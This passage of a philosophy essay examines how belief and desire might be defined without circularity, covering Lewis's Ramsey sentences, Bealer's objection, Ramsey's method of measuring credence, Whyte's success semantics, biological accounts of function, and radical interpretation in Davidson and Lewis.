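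Pia's desire is the second member of the same pair. Neither definition contains "belief", "desire" or any other mental word, and someone who had never heard these words could use the definitions to find the two states in her brain. This is the strongest form of the functionalist answer. Either of the new clauses is enough to rule out the reversed order, since that order fails if clouds do not cause N₂.

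More behaviour can also break the tie, but it may identify the wrong state as the belief. Suppose that, instead of the clauses about causes, we add a third state, z, and say that x and z together cause people to bring in the washing. We intend x to be a belief in rain, y a desire to stay dry and z a desire for dry washing. But take Tom, who hates wet clothes. This desire makes him take an umbrella because he believes he is about to walk through rain, and makes him bring in the washing because he believes the rain will reach his washing line. The theory can have exactly one realization in Tom, in which x is his desire and y and z are his beliefs. Adding that dark clouds cause x would rule this out, since clouds cause Tom's beliefs about rain and not his dislike of wet clothes.

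Theories like these therefore distinguish belief from desire mainly by their causes. Perception can cause desires as well as beliefs, as when the sight of a cake makes someone want cake. The theory only has to give the two states different causes.

The clause about dark clouds is also too simple. Bealer argued that stimuli affect beliefs and desires only with the help of other beliefs and desires, as in his case of the medical text. Clouds make Pia expect rain only because she believes that dark clouds bring rain. The clause should therefore be that dark clouds cause x in someone who is also in state w, and w needs clauses of its own. This does not make the definition circular, because w is another variable. But it means three clauses will never be enough, and the theory can distinguish belief from desire only if it describes a good part of the mind at once.

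A small theory also has too few clauses to tolerate error as Lewis allows. Suppose we require only two of our three clauses to hold. If last winter's chill also left Pia with a cough, then N₁ and whatever state produces the cough are a second realization, because clouds cause N₁ and the chill caused the state behind the cough. Lewis can reply that N₁ and N₂ fit better, since they satisfy all three clauses, and that in a theory with hundreds of platitudes no such accidental pair would satisfy most of them.

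### Endlessly many beliefs

The umbrella theory is about one belief and one desire. But people can believe that it will rain, that it will rain on Tuesday, that it will rain on Tuesday and snow on Wednesday, and so on without end. If every belief needed its own variable, nobody could write down a theory that covered them all.

Lewis answers that there is only one state of belief, which relates people to propositions. He compares it to temperature, which relates objects to numbers. We do not need a separate concept for each number of degrees. The platitudes about belief can then be general:

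For any person, act and proposition q, if the person desires q and believes that the act will bring q about, the person tends to do the act.

To form the Ramsey sentence, we replace "desires" and "believes" with variables for two relations, D and B. These two variables now cover every belief and desire anyone could have. The platitude is also no longer symmetrical, because exchanging belief and desire gives the false claim that people who believe q and want an act to bring q about tend to do the act. But this asymmetry helps distinguish belief from desire only if something determines which proposition goes with which state. In the umbrella theory, the clouds connect N₁ with rain.

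Functionalists also have to explain how a brain state can be related to a proposition, since a proposition is not something in the brain. In *Mind and Meaning* (1981), Brian Loar used propositions to label states, much as we use numbers to label temperatures. The labelling is right if the causal relations between the states match the logical relations between the propositions. For example, the state labelled "it will rain and it will be cold" should tend to produce the state labelled "it will rain".

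Hartry Field, in *Mental Representation* (1978), proposed instead that belief and desire relate people to sentences in the brain. On this kind of view, Pia believes that it will rain if her brain stores, in the way it stores beliefs, an inner sentence that means that it will rain. Desires are inner sentences that the brain stores and uses in a different way. A finite stock of inner words can form endlessly many sentences, just as English words can. The causal roles then have to explain only what makes a stored sentence a belief or a desire, and a separate theory has to explain what the sentence means.

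### Whether a behaviourist could say the same

Schlosser argues in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* that behaviourists can use Ramsey sentences to avoid the circularity, though most philosophers assume that only functionalists can. A disposition usually has a causal basis, a property of the thing that would produce the relevant behaviour. The basis of a glass's fragility, for example, is its molecular structure. The basis may belong to only part of the thing. A person's disposition to fall asleep when tired depends on some parts of the body but not on the toes.

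The bases of two dispositions can also interfere with each other. Someone who is exhausted but has drunk a lot of coffee may stay awake, because whatever makes people jittery after coffee acts on whatever makes them fall asleep when tired. So a behaviourist can say that two internal states, x and y, are the bases of behavioural dispositions and cause umbrella-taking together but not alone. This is our first umbrella theory. Schlosser thinks behaviourists missed this solution because they analysed dispositions as statements about what a whole person *would* do, which leaves out the internal states that interact.

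If functionalists and behaviourists can use the same Ramsey sentence, they must disagree about something else. According to Schlosser, they disagree about representation, because only functionalists allow internal states that carry contents. He argues that behaviourism fails for lack of such states, since most desires and intentions are for outcomes and not for particular acts. For example, someone may intend to take a master's degree in law before having any idea how to go about it, so the intention is not a disposition to perform any type of behaviour.

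Schlosser is right that the way out of the circle is to quantify over internal states, whatever we call the resulting theory. His account of the difference is less convincing when we apply it to Lewis. Lewis's postulate relates people to propositions without mentioning inner sentences or any other vehicle of content. If propositions are only labels, as Loar thought, a behaviourist who already accepts interacting internal states might accept the labels too. The intention to study law also doesn't have to correspond to one kind of behaviour. The theory could define it partly by the planning it causes, and the planning by what the person later does. Such a theory is very far from Ryle's, but it need not contain inner sentences.

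### Wanting not to be in pain

Everyone knows that pain causes a desire not to be in pain. The word "pain" appears twice in this platitude, once for the state that causes the desire and once in the description of what the person desires. Lewis's method replaces both occurrences with the same variable. If P is the variable for pain and D is the variable for desire, the platitude becomes:

Someone who has P tends to stand in relation D to the proposition that he or she does not have P.

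Suppose Pia has stubbed her toe, and P in humans is the firing of C-fibres. Then she stands in relation D to the proposition that her C-fibres are not firing, which by our definition means that she desires her C-fibres not to fire. But Pia has never heard of C-fibres, and this is also the wrong desire to attribute to her. If a surgeon replaced her C-fibres with silicon threads that did the same job, none would be firing, but her toe would still hurt. The replacement would satisfy the desire in the definition without satisfying her real desire, which is for the pain to stop.

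If we keep the second "pain" instead of replacing it, Pia has the right desire, but the definition is circular again because it contains the word "pain".

This is a simple version of an objection to functionalism that Bealer raised in *Self-Consciousness* (1997). His main example is the principle that someone who is in pain and attends to their own experience will be self-consciously aware that they are in pain. He chose this kind of awareness because its range is narrow. Nobody can be aware in this way of having corneas or blue eyes, so it is especially implausible that Pia is aware in this way of her C-fibres. The objection applies to any theory that mentions thoughts about thoughts, which even Harman's man with the hammer has.

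Bealer argues that functionalists have no good reason to leave such inconvenient principles out of the theory, since they wanted to define mental states by *all* their characteristic interactions. Leaving them out would not remove the wrong contents either, because any states that fit the full theory also fit the shorter one. The shorter definition would therefore still allow someone to be self-consciously aware that their C-fibres are firing.

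Lewis assumes that T-terms occur purely referentially in the postulate, so that only what they name matters. "Pain" does not seem to occur this way in "she wants not to be in pain", just as "X" does not in "the butler believes that X fired the shots". In the same paper, Lewis considers adding a platitude of this kind to the postulate, that nobody believes they are in pain unless they are. He neither accepts nor rejects it, but he cannot dismiss such platitudes as too exotic to matter.

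One reply is that the platitude may mean pain makes Pia want *this* to stop, where "this" refers directly to the state she is in. If that state is the firing of C-fibres, she wants the firing to stop, whether or not she knows it, just as a listener who wants X arrested wants Plum arrested. McCullagh (2000), in *Functionalism and Self-Consciousness*, finds a similar reading of Bealer's principle not at all implausible. This reading suits Lewis well, because for him pain in humans *is* the state that fills the role.

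However, the reading does not help with thoughts about pain in general. In *The Self-Consciousness Argument*, Bealer imagines a human and a creature with a different physical make-up, each thinking that it is thinking something. Both can infer that someone is thinking something, and they then agree, which they could not do if one were thinking about a human brain state and the other about an alien one. Likewise, if Pia correctly believes that a Martian is in pain, her belief cannot be that its C-fibres are firing, since it has none.

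Field's inner sentences let the theory describe Pia's desire not to be in pain without using "pain" itself, because the theory can mention the inner word in her desire instead. But to escape the circularity, we also need to know what the inner word means. Bealer considers the inner word for thinking. If we say it means thinking, we use the word we were trying to define. If we say it means whatever relation normally causes the brain to store sentences with that word in them, that relation has to be thinking itself. Bealer says that this gives up the functionalist's aim of defining thinking wholly in terms of the physical states that realize it.

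### Two replies to Bealer

Michael Tooley replied that we need two kinds of variable. What causes Pia's desire is a property in the world, while what occurs in the content of her desire is a concept. We know the outline of his definitions from Bealer (2001), in *The Self-Consciousness Argument*, an earlier paper with the same main title. Applied to our example, with a repair that Bealer suggests, the definition would be roughly this:

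The concept of pain is the only concept C such that, necessarily, C applies to someone if and only if they have some property that injury causes and that causes both wincing and a desire not to fall under C.

The firing of C-fibres can be P, but it is not part of what Pia desires. After the surgeon's operation she has a different P and still falls under C, so her desire is still unsatisfied, as it should be. The phrase "necessarily … exactly when" repairs Tooley's formulation, which required only that *if* C applies to someone, the rest follows. Any concept that applies to nothing would meet that requirement.

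Bealer answers that Tooley has conceded the point. The variable C stands for the concept of pain itself, so the definition no longer constructs pain out of physical states alone. Many functionalists had hoped that a complete physical description of Pia, together with the right definitions, would logically imply that she is in pain. To deduce this, we would have to replace each variable with something in the physical description, and Bealer argues that the description contains nothing that could replace C.

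This may be a serious problem for someone who wants to solve the mind-body problem by definition, but it does not bring back the circularity that Harman complained of. We don't have to understand a variable beforehand, even if it turns out to stand for pain. Similarly, we can pick out the tallest person in a room by comparing everyone there, including that person. Bealer accepts that a definition of thinking with a variable for the thinking relation avoids both the wrong contents and the undefined word. He objects only that functionalists are not entitled to it. So Tooley's answer works as a way to define mental words together without using them, provided that only one concept fits the definition.

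McCullagh also tries to keep the physical variables. He suggests that Pia desires not to have any physical property that plays the role of pain in her. We then have to say what that role is. We cannot do so by writing out our whole psychological theory, because the theory includes the clause about Pia's desire, and we would have to write the theory inside itself endlessly.

His solution is to use a shorter theory inside the clause, one that omits every statement in which a mental word occurs in the content of a mental state. The shorter theory could include "injury causes pain" and "pain makes people believe that something is wrong with their body", but not "pain causes a desire not to be in pain". We can form its Ramsey sentence in the ordinary way. The full theory then describes Pia as wanting not to have a property that fills the role of pain in the shorter theory. The definition contains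 no mental words and avoids the regress, and the same method works for thoughts about thoughts about thoughts.

The shorter theory could be the whole truth only about a creature that never thinks about its own mind. So people must identify their own pains, beliefs and desires by roles that such states could also have in an unreflective creature. McCullagh finds this plausible for pains, which we might identify by a role that something could play in a gerbil. He also finds it plausible for beliefs, since a clever animal could believe that the sun is shining without having any thoughts about beliefs. The umbrella theory supports him here because it distinguishes a belief from a desire without mentioning thoughts about thoughts.

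It is less plausible that Pia is thinking about causal roles at all when she wants her toe to stop hurting. McCullagh admits that non-functionalists do not seem to think of their pains this way. He replies that if functionalism is true, the contents he assigns are at least true and false in the right circumstances, whereas contents about C-fibres are not.

This in turn depends on whether the shorter theory picks out the right state. Injury might also cause a reflex state in Pia's spinal cord that makes her wince. The most obvious difference between pain and the reflex is that pain makes her want to be rid of it, but McCullagh has to leave that platitude out. If nothing else in the shorter theory excluded the reflex, Pia's desire would be unsatisfied after an anaesthetic that stopped the pain but left the reflex. He can exclude it with the platitude that pain causes people to believe something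 is wrong with their bodies, because a spinal reflex does not cause beliefs. But he needs enough platitudes of this kind for every mental state that people can think about.

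## Fixing one attitude first

A joint definition of belief and desire needs a theory that covers much of the mind at once, so some philosophers have looked for a smaller starting point. An observer who already knows how much a commuter dislikes getting wet can work out the commuter's credence in rain by division. Similarly, if we could establish a few of an agent's desires without mentioning beliefs, or a few beliefs without mentioning desires, we might be able to work out the rest.

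### Ramsey's measurement of belief

Ramsey tried this in *Truth and Probability* (1926), three years before *Theories*. He wanted to show that the laws of probability are the logic of partial belief, so he first had to explain what a degree of belief is. He thought "degree of belief" had no precise meaning until somebody said how to measure one. He set out to measure how far a person is prepared to act on a belief, rather than the feeling of conviction, because beliefs matter in practice as a basis for action.

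The difficulty is that acts also depend on desires. Ramsey explained his solution very briefly, and *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality* (Elliott 2017) reconstructs the reasoning behind it. We begin with the agent's preferences among outcomes, and among gambles that give one outcome if a proposition is true and another if it is false. We assume that she prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility. Greek letters stand for both outcomes and their utilities, which we do not yet know.

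We then look for a proposition N that does not matter to her, in the sense that every outcome is worth the same to her whether N is true or false. Ramsey called such a proposition *ethically neutral*, although the idea has nothing to do with ethics. A natural candidate is that a certain coin will land heads. Suppose she prefers α to β, and we ask her to choose between two gambles:

- α if N, β if not
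- β if N, α if not

If she thinks N more likely than not, she will prefer the gamble that gives her the better outcome, α, if N is true. If she thinks N less likely than not, she will prefer the other gamble. So if she is indifferent, her credence in N must be 1/2. Writing x for her credence, indifference means that xα + (1 − x)β = xβ + (1 − x)α, which simplifies to (2x − 1)(α − β) = 0. Since α and β differ in value to her, x is 1/2.

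We have now found one of her credences without knowing how much she wants anything. We only needed to know that she prefers α to β.

Next we use N to compare differences in utility. We can work out the order of outcomes from her preferences among them, but not whether she prefers α to β by as much as she prefers γ to δ. Suppose she is indifferent between "α if N, δ if not" and "β if N, γ if not". Then ½α + ½δ = ½β + ½γ, so α − β = γ − δ. By repeating this comparison we can mark out equal steps of utility, as on a thermometer. Ramsey listed eight axioms about preference and claimed, without proof, that they are enough to produce such a scale, on which only the zero and the unit are arbitrary.

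Once we have the utilities, we can measure her credence in any other proposition p. We look for an outcome α such that she is indifferent between having α for certain and the gamble "β if p, γ if not". If her credence in p is x, then α = xβ + (1 − x)γ, and so

x = (α − γ) / (β − γ).

For example, if α is worth 3, β is worth 10 and γ is worth 0, her credence in p is 3/10, or 0.3. A different choice of zero and unit would give the same credence, because the credence is a ratio of differences in value.

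This is enough to tell our two commuters apart. Both take the umbrella, because for each of them credence in rain multiplied by dislike of getting wet comes to 5. Let a dry walk with nothing to carry be worth 0 and carrying the umbrella −2, and let N be the proposition that the coin lands heads. We first find a burden such that the commuter is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and tossing the coin for that burden or nothing. This burden must be worth −4. We then find another such that the commuter is indifferent between the −4 burden and tossing the coin for the umbrella or the new burden, which must be worth −6. Repeating this step gives a series of burdens, starting with the umbrella, each worse than the last by 2. For the commuter who mildly dislikes getting wet, a soaking is exactly as bad as the fifth burden, at −10. For the one with the manuscript, it is as bad as the twenty-fifth,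 at −50.

Both commuters are indifferent between a burden worth −5 and going out with nothing, which means a soaking if it rains and a dry walk if it doesn't. (One of Ramsey's axioms is that there is an outcome halfway between any two, so there is one worth −5, halfway between −4 and −6.) Their credences in rain are therefore −5/−10, or 0.5, and −5/−50, or 0.1. We did not have to assume that the umbrella bothers them equally, because each commuter's unit cancels out.

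### Propositions nobody cares about

N has to be neutral because otherwise its truth might change what the outcomes are worth. In an example of Elliott's, the outcomes are having a puppy and having a kitten, and the proposition is that puppies spread disease but kittens do not. Suppose a kitten is worth 5 to the agent in any case, while a puppy is worth 9 if puppies are harmless and 7 if they spread disease. Let her credence that they spread disease be 2/3. Then the expected utilities are:

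- a puppy if they spread disease, a kitten if not: (2/3 × 7) + (1/3 × 5) = 19/3
- a kitten if they spread disease, a puppy if not: (2/3 × 5) + (1/3 × 9) = 19/3

She is indifferent, so Ramsey's test would give her a credence of 1/2 when it is really 2/3. The test goes wrong in this way only if the proposition affects the value of some outcomes more than others. If heads made every outcome better for her by the same amount, both gambles would improve equally and the test would still work.

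Ramsey did not need neutrality for the final step because he required β to include the truth of p and γ to include its falsity, so their utilities already take p into account. The umbrella example meets this requirement, since the soaking happens only if it rains and the dry walk only if it doesn't. The swapped gambles cannot meet it because they pair α with N in one gamble and with not-N in the other. If α included N, one of the gambles would offer something impossible. So although Ramsey had first described his outcomes as whole possible worlds, which specify every fact, he had to leave α and β vague about N.

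Ramsey needed neutral propositions, but it is doubtful that any exist. He relied on a version of Wittgenstein's logical atomism, the view that each basic fact could have been different while all the others stayed the same. A basic proposition is neutral for someone if they never care which of two worlds is actual when the worlds differ only in whether that proposition is true. Jordan Howard Sobel objected that even "Dan Quayle has an even number of hairs on his head" is neutral for almost nobody, because there are worlds in which one has bet money on it. Elliott replies that two worlds that differ only in Quayle's hair have the same payouts, so the bet makes no difference. But few philosophers now accept the atomism this reply depends on.

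Without atomism, we might call a proposition neutral if adding it or its negation to any other proposition makes no difference to how much the agent wants that other proposition to be true. Elliott shows that a coin toss fails this test, using the proposition that either the coin lands heads and I receive $100,000, or it does not and I get kicked in the shins. If we add that the coin lands heads, I get the money, and if we add that it does not, I get the kick. We can construct a proposition like this for anything that might be true or false, so no useful proposition is neutral in this sense. We could avoid this problem by considering only the outcomes that appear in the gambles, though Elliott sees no good reason to believe that ordinary agents have neutral propositions even then. It would be odd to conclude that people who have none lack degrees of belief.

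His alternative is to use different outcomes that the agent values equally. Let α and α′ be worth the same to her, and β and β′ also worth the same, though less than α. We compare:

- α if p, β if not
- β′ if p, α′ if not

We choose α and β′ to include the truth of p, and β and α′ to include its falsity. Then neither gamble is impossible, and no outcome changes in value according to whether p is true. The algebra is the same as before, so if she is indifferent, her credence in p is 1/2. She may still care a great deal about p in other circumstances. Elliott compares differences in utility in the same way, using equally valued substitutes wherever a gamble would otherwise be impossible.

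This requires, for any two outcomes, a proposition in which the agent has credence 1/2 and equally valued versions of the outcomes, one in which the proposition is true and one in which it is false. Elliott thinks we can usually find these. For example, most people would value two worlds equally if they differed only in how a fair coin landed, long ago and far away, when nobody had bet on it or was watching. He admits that some worlds may have no equally valued counterpart, and expects that in such cases we could measure only some of the agent's utilities and credences.

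Given this assumption and several others about preference, Elliott proves that exactly one set of credences fits the agent's choices between simple gambles, and that her utilities are fixed apart from the zero and the unit. Some later theorems of this kind give a less definite answer. The proof also allows credences that break the laws of probability. For example, someone could be more confident that it will rain on Tuesday than that it will rain this week. Elliott considers this an advantage because real people make such mistakes, but it means giving up Ramsey's hope that anyone whose beliefs we can measure must obey those laws.

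### How far Ramsey escapes the circle

Ramsey finds one credence, uses it to measure all the utilities, and then uses the utilities to measure the other credences. He therefore doesn't measure all of desire before any of belief, or all of belief before any of desire. He never needs a number that he can find only at a later stage, so his procedure is not circular as a method of measurement.

Ramsey needs a theory of how credences and utilities produce choices, and he assumes that people maximise expected utility. He knew that psychologists had abandoned this theory, but thought it close enough to the truth for deliberate choices, just as Newtonian mechanics is useful though false. If an agent chooses by some other rule, her preferences may come from credences and utilities quite different from those his method assigns her. Assuming the theory also means assuming some of the laws of probability.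 As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out, Ramsey's definition presupposes that an agent's credences in a proposition and in its negation add up to 1.

The agent also has to understand the gambles and believe they are on offer. To measure how much a commuter dislikes getting wet, we asked him to compare a soaking with a series of burdens, as though we could give him either. Ramsey saw that we would have to persuade people that we had "the power of the Almighty". But as Richard Jeffrey objected, a commuter who believed we controlled the weather would probably no longer have credence 0.1 in rain. Ramsey had rejected an older method of measuring belief by bets partly because offering someone a bet may change their opinion. Richard Bradley suggests asking people to choose *as if* the options were available, which would disturb their beliefs less. However,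 they would still need to understand the question and want to answer it honestly.

Elliott's version has similar difficulties. His outcomes are whole possible worlds, which nobody can imagine in full detail. The agent must also have infinitely many preferences, and the longer we spend discovering them, the more likely she is to change her mind.

Ramsey's method would not help someone who understood neither "belief" nor "desire". A preference for one gamble over another is itself an attitude, and it depends on what the agent thinks the gambles are. Harman's complaint was about explaining these words in terms of behaviour, whereas Ramsey's method starts with an agent whose preferences we already know.

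Elliott suggests reading Ramsey more charitably. Ramsey described the degree of a belief as a causal property of it, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it", so we can treat the theorem as a precise statement of what credences and utilities jointly cause. On this reading, Ramsey puts neither attitude first. He supplies a much more detailed theory than the umbrella platitudes, and we could apply Lewis's method to it. Ramsey may not have been content with a psychological account, since in a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he replaced it with the idea that the laws of probability are conditions for consistently maximising expected utility.

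We could also begin with belief. Suppose we knew, for any two propositions, which the agent thinks more likely. She would have credence 1/2 in any proposition she thinks as likely as its negation. Elliott notes that if her ranking were rich and consistent enough, we could use a theorem of Bruno de Finetti's to derive all her credences without any gambles, and then infer her utilities from her choices. But we would still have to discover the ranking, and her answers to our questions would be more behaviour to interpret.

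### Beliefs as conditions for success

Ramsey's method measures how strongly somebody believes that it will rain, but it doesn't explain what makes a state of theirs a belief about rain. The simple umbrella theory relied on dark clouds to connect N₁, Pia's brain state, with rain. *Success semantics* instead connects beliefs with the world through their effects. Jamie Whyte developed the theory in the early 1990s from Ramsey's ideas about how true beliefs lead to successful action (Shojaeenejad 2017, *Success Semantics*). For example, suppose someone who wants exactly one desk in their room turns down a friend's offer of a desk. If they did so because they believed that there was already a desk in the room, declining gets them what they want if and only if that belief is true.

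According to Whyte, the content of a belief is the condition that would be enough for the acts the belief causes to fulfil the desires behind them. This must cover every desire the belief could serve. Pia takes an umbrella because she is in N₁ and wants to stay dry, but the umbrella would keep her dry on a sunny day too, so this act does not show that N₁ is about rain. If she also wants her seedlings watered, N₁ makes her plant them out today, which will work only if it rains.

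One true belief is often not enough for success. If Pia is right about the rain but wrongly thinks her umbrella has no holes, she will get wet. Chisholm raised the same difficulty for Braithwaite with his example of a man at Niagara Falls. Shojaeenejad suggests that we begin with the contents of whole sets of beliefs, and that a true belief need only make success more likely, an idea he takes from Bence Nanay. Rain makes it more likely that planting out the seedlings will get them watered, even if some of Pia's other beliefs about gardening are false.

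The more serious objection is that success means getting what one wants, so we have to know what the agent's desires are for. The natural answer is that a desire is for whatever the acts it causes would bring about if the beliefs behind them were true. We would then be explaining the contents of beliefs and desires in terms of each other.

Ramsification by itself would not help much here, because these two principles constrain N₁ and N₂ so little. Given only that someone takes the umbrella, N₁ and N₂ could be a belief that it will rain and a desire to stay dry. They could also be a belief that carrying an umbrella will please Pia's aunt and a desire to please her aunt. In each case, if the belief is true, the act fulfils the desire. We need some further fact to connect at least a few of these states with the world.

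### Whyte's basic desires

Whyte proposed that for certain *basic* desires, what the agent wants is whatever ends the desire and reinforces the act that led to it. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, gives the example of someone who wants chocolate, goes to the fridge and gets some. Getting the chocolate ends the desire and makes the person more likely to go to the fridge next time. We can describe both effects without mentioning beliefs.

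Something can end a desire without being what the person wanted, contrary to what Bertrand Russell once proposed. A glass of sour milk can take away a person's appetite, and a lifetime of failure can end an ambition, but nobody wanted the sour milk or the failure. Whyte's theory excludes the sour milk because drinking it does not encourage anyone to do the same the next time they are hungry.

But fake chocolate that tastes just like the real thing would also end the desire and reinforce the trip to the fridge, so by Whyte's test, someone who wants real chocolate wants fake chocolate just as much. The test can also fail in the opposite way. If a friend slips a bar of chocolate into Pia's bag without her noticing, she has the chocolate she wanted, but she keeps looking for some, and nothing she did is reinforced. Most desires end when the agent *believes* she has what she wanted, and the theory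 was supposed to do without beliefs.

Whyte tried to solve this by requiring that the outcome would still end and reinforce the desire however much the agent's perception improved. Someone with a finer palate would notice the fake chocolate. But a finer palate might also change what she wants, so that ordinary chocolate no longer satisfied her. And if we count only the improvements that help her tell whether she has got what she wants, we already need to know what she wants. Anandi Hattiangadi argued that this makes Whyte's solution circular.

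Shojaeenejad answers by starting with simpler desires, which he calls *immediate* desires. These are desires for experiences, such as a chocolate-like taste. Fake chocolate fulfils this desire, so it is no longer a counterexample. The person also doesn't need to believe that she is having the experience, since the taste itself ends the desire. This is a better starting point than Whyte's, although it assumes that we can identify tastes and pains without already knowing what people believe and want. Lewis, for one, defined pain together with the other mental states.

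### Getting from basic desires to the rest

Even with a secure set of basic desires, we still need to explain all the others. Someone who wants to be cremated will not be there to have the desire extinguished by its fulfilment, or to learn from it. The same is true of someone who wants their distant descendants to prosper. Whyte therefore proposed three steps:

1. Use extinction and reinforcement to find the contents of basic desires.
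2. Use those desires to find the contents of the beliefs that combine with them.
3. Use those beliefs to find the contents of the remaining desires.

Chandler argues that this cannot work. Suppose we know that Pia has a basic desire for chocolate, and we want to know the content of the belief that sends her to the fridge. If this belief never combines with any other desire, we can work out its content, but it won't help us understand other desires. Suppose instead that it also combines with Pia's desire to bake a cake for her niece. Whyte defines a belief's content by its role in fulfilling *any* desire it could serve, so we need to know what the second desire is for before we can work out the content of the belief. But we were hoping to use the belief to explain that desire.

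Chandler also doubts the principle behind the third step. If all Pia's beliefs are true, her trip to the fridge will get her the chocolate, but it may also be guaranteed to turn on the fridge light, which she does not want. So we cannot say that a desire is for whatever its acts are guaranteed to bring about when the beliefs behind them are true.

Shojaeenejad divides beliefs and desires into levels. Immediate desires give content to the simplest beliefs, those beliefs give content to a second level of desires, and so on. This avoids Chandler's dilemma only if we work out each belief's content from desires at its own level. But the belief that there is chocolate in the fridge can serve both a craving for its taste and a plan to bake for a niece. If we consider only the craving, the belief might just as well be that there is something in the fridge that *tastes* like chocolate. To give the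 belief its ordinary content, we need the more complicated desires, which we have not yet explained.

A better response to Chandler would be to give up the fixed order. We could hold the contents of the immediate desires constant and define all the other contents together, as Lewis would, much as we can solve two equations for two unknowns once we know a third. This is not circular, and the immediate desires rule out some wrong assignments of content. But it makes success semantics a form of joint definition, and we would still have to show that only one assignment fits.

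### What desires are for

Whyte looks at how rewards shape a desire during one person's life, whereas Ruth Millikan and David Papineau look at what natural selection shaped beliefs and desires to do. The function of a heart is to pump blood because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts helping their owners survive by pumping blood. A diseased heart that no longer pumps still has the same function.

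The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one such account, in which a desire is for whatever it has the biological function of bringing about, whether or not it in fact disposes the person to act. Suppose our ancestors benefited from a craving for sweet things because it led them to eat sugar. Then the desire is for sugar, and an artificial sweetener does not fulfil it, even if it ends the craving and makes someone buy the same drink again. This account avoids the problem of fake chocolate without appealing to what a more discerning person would notice.

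We can then say that a belief's content is the condition under which the acts it leads to achieve their purpose. Millikan applied much the same idea to simple signals. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. The slap means danger because diving is useful only when there is danger. A beaver that slaps the water by mistake still signals danger, just as Pia can believe that it will rain when it won't.

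Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, defends a detailed theory of mental representation along these lines, and kept it in the partly revised text of 2013. Since we can explain natural selection without using words like "believe" and "want", this approach offers a more independent account of basic desires than Whyte's. However, it is not always clear which effect counts as the function. Our ancestors' taste for sweet things led them to eat ripe fruit, which gave them sugar and therefore energy. All of these helped them to survive, and we may not be able to tell from history alone which of them the desire is for.

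Desires that nobody had until recently are harder to explain. None of our ancestors left more children because they wanted a master's degree in law. We could say that evolution gave us a general ability to form new desires, and that the function of each new desire depends on the beliefs that produced it. But then we would need the contents of the beliefs to find the contents of the desires, and Chandler's problem would return. We could instead appeal to what people have learned from experience, as Whyte does, but then we would face the problem of fake chocolate again.

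A thought experiment of Donald Davidson's raises another difficulty. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical copy of a living person. If it rains, the copy picks up an umbrella and says it wants to stay dry. The biological account implies that the copy has no beliefs or desires, because nothing in it has a history of selection, whereas Lewis's account implies that it has both, because its states have the right causes and effects.

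Papineau could reply that philosophers should begin with our best scientific theories of the mind, not with what we ordinarily mean. He can then accept a surprising verdict about an imaginary copy, just as a chemist can deny that a liquid with a different composition is water even if it looks like water. This reply is reasonable, but it limits how much his theory can help with the circularity. People used the words "believe" and "want" correctly long before anyone had heard of natural selection. So even if the history of a desire might explain what makes it a desire for sugar, they cannot have learned the word "want" by learning about that history.

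## Interpreting the whole agent under rationality and charity

Unlike Ramsey, Whyte and Papineau, who each started from a small part of the mind and tried to work out the rest, Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett start with the whole agent. Roughly, they hold that an agent's beliefs and desires are the ones that together make the best sense of what the agent does. When an interpreter has to find them without first knowing anything about what the agent believes, wants or means, philosophers call the task *radical interpretation*.

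### Davidson on belief and meaning

Davidson's version grew out of a thought experiment by his teacher W. V. Quine. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the translator guesses that it means "Lo, a rabbit". But "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" fits the evidence equally well, since wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one. Quine concluded that no fact makes either translation the right one.

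Davidson's interpreter begins with the sentences that a speaker holds true and the circumstances in which she holds them true. Suppose she holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby. She does so partly because of what the sentence means in her language and partly because of what she believes about the weather. The interpreter could infer either the meaning or the belief from the other, but knows neither at the start.

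The umbrella example has the same structure, with desire in the place of meaning. Davidson used the comparison himself, and much of his early work was in decision theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*. *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* cites Ramsey and observes that a choice generally depends both on how much we value the possible consequences and on how likely we think they are. Ramsey separated these two factors by finding a proposition in which the agent has credence 1/2. Davidson separates belief from meaning by using the principle of charity, the assumption that the speaker believes roughly what a reasonable person would believe in her position. The interpreter works out from this what her sentences mean, then revises both the beliefs and the meanings as more evidence comes in.

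Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, reports that Davidson later divided the principle of charity into two. The principle of coherence is that the speaker is largely rational in thought and action, and the principle of correspondence is, roughly, that she is mostly right about the world around her. Ludwig thinks coherence is a condition on having attitudes at all. We would not say someone believes there is a gun in the desk drawer unless we also took her to believe that guns fire bullets, that drawers open, and many similar things.

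Some psychologists have argued that people are not very rational. In one well-known experiment, subjects see four cards marked E, C, 5 and 4, and have to check whether every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. They should turn over the E and the 4, but many turn over the E and the 5. Ludwig replies that we can describe this as a mistake only because we already take the subjects to be largely reasonable. We assume, for example, that they believe there are cards in front of them and want to do what the experimenter asked. The reply is convincing, but it leaves open how irrational someone could be before we stopped calling them an agent. Ludwig accepts that there is no precise cutoff.

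Davidson thought it was too much to expect anyone to reduce belief, desire and meaning to something behavioural, neurological or physiological. He also did not think we could analyse any of the three in terms of the other two. So he does not offer the non-circular definition that Harman asked for. He explains how the three concepts fit together and what evidence we have for applying them, but someone who had none of them could not acquire them from his account. His interpreter's evidence already includes an attitude, since to hold a sentence true is to believe it is true. Byrne argues in *Interpretivism* that Davidson should not have been satisfied with this, because he also thought we can recover what people mean and believe from sounds and movements that anyone can observe.

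### Lewis's problem about Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, began with less. We know nothing about what a man called Karl thinks or means, but we know every physical fact about him: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what his particles are doing, and how all of this depends on what happened earlier. Lewis calls these facts P. From P we have to work out:

- Ao, Karl's beliefs and desires as we would express them in our language;
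- Ak, the same beliefs and desires as Karl would express them in his;
- M, the meanings of the sentences of Karl's language.

Lewis's question about what Karl believes, wants and means was "how do the facts determine these facts?", rather than how anyone could find them out. He assumed that two Karls who were exactly alike physically could not differ in any of these respects.

Our common-sense theory of persons connects P with the rest. Lewis summarised this theory in six principles, of which rationalization and charity are the most important for beliefs and desires.

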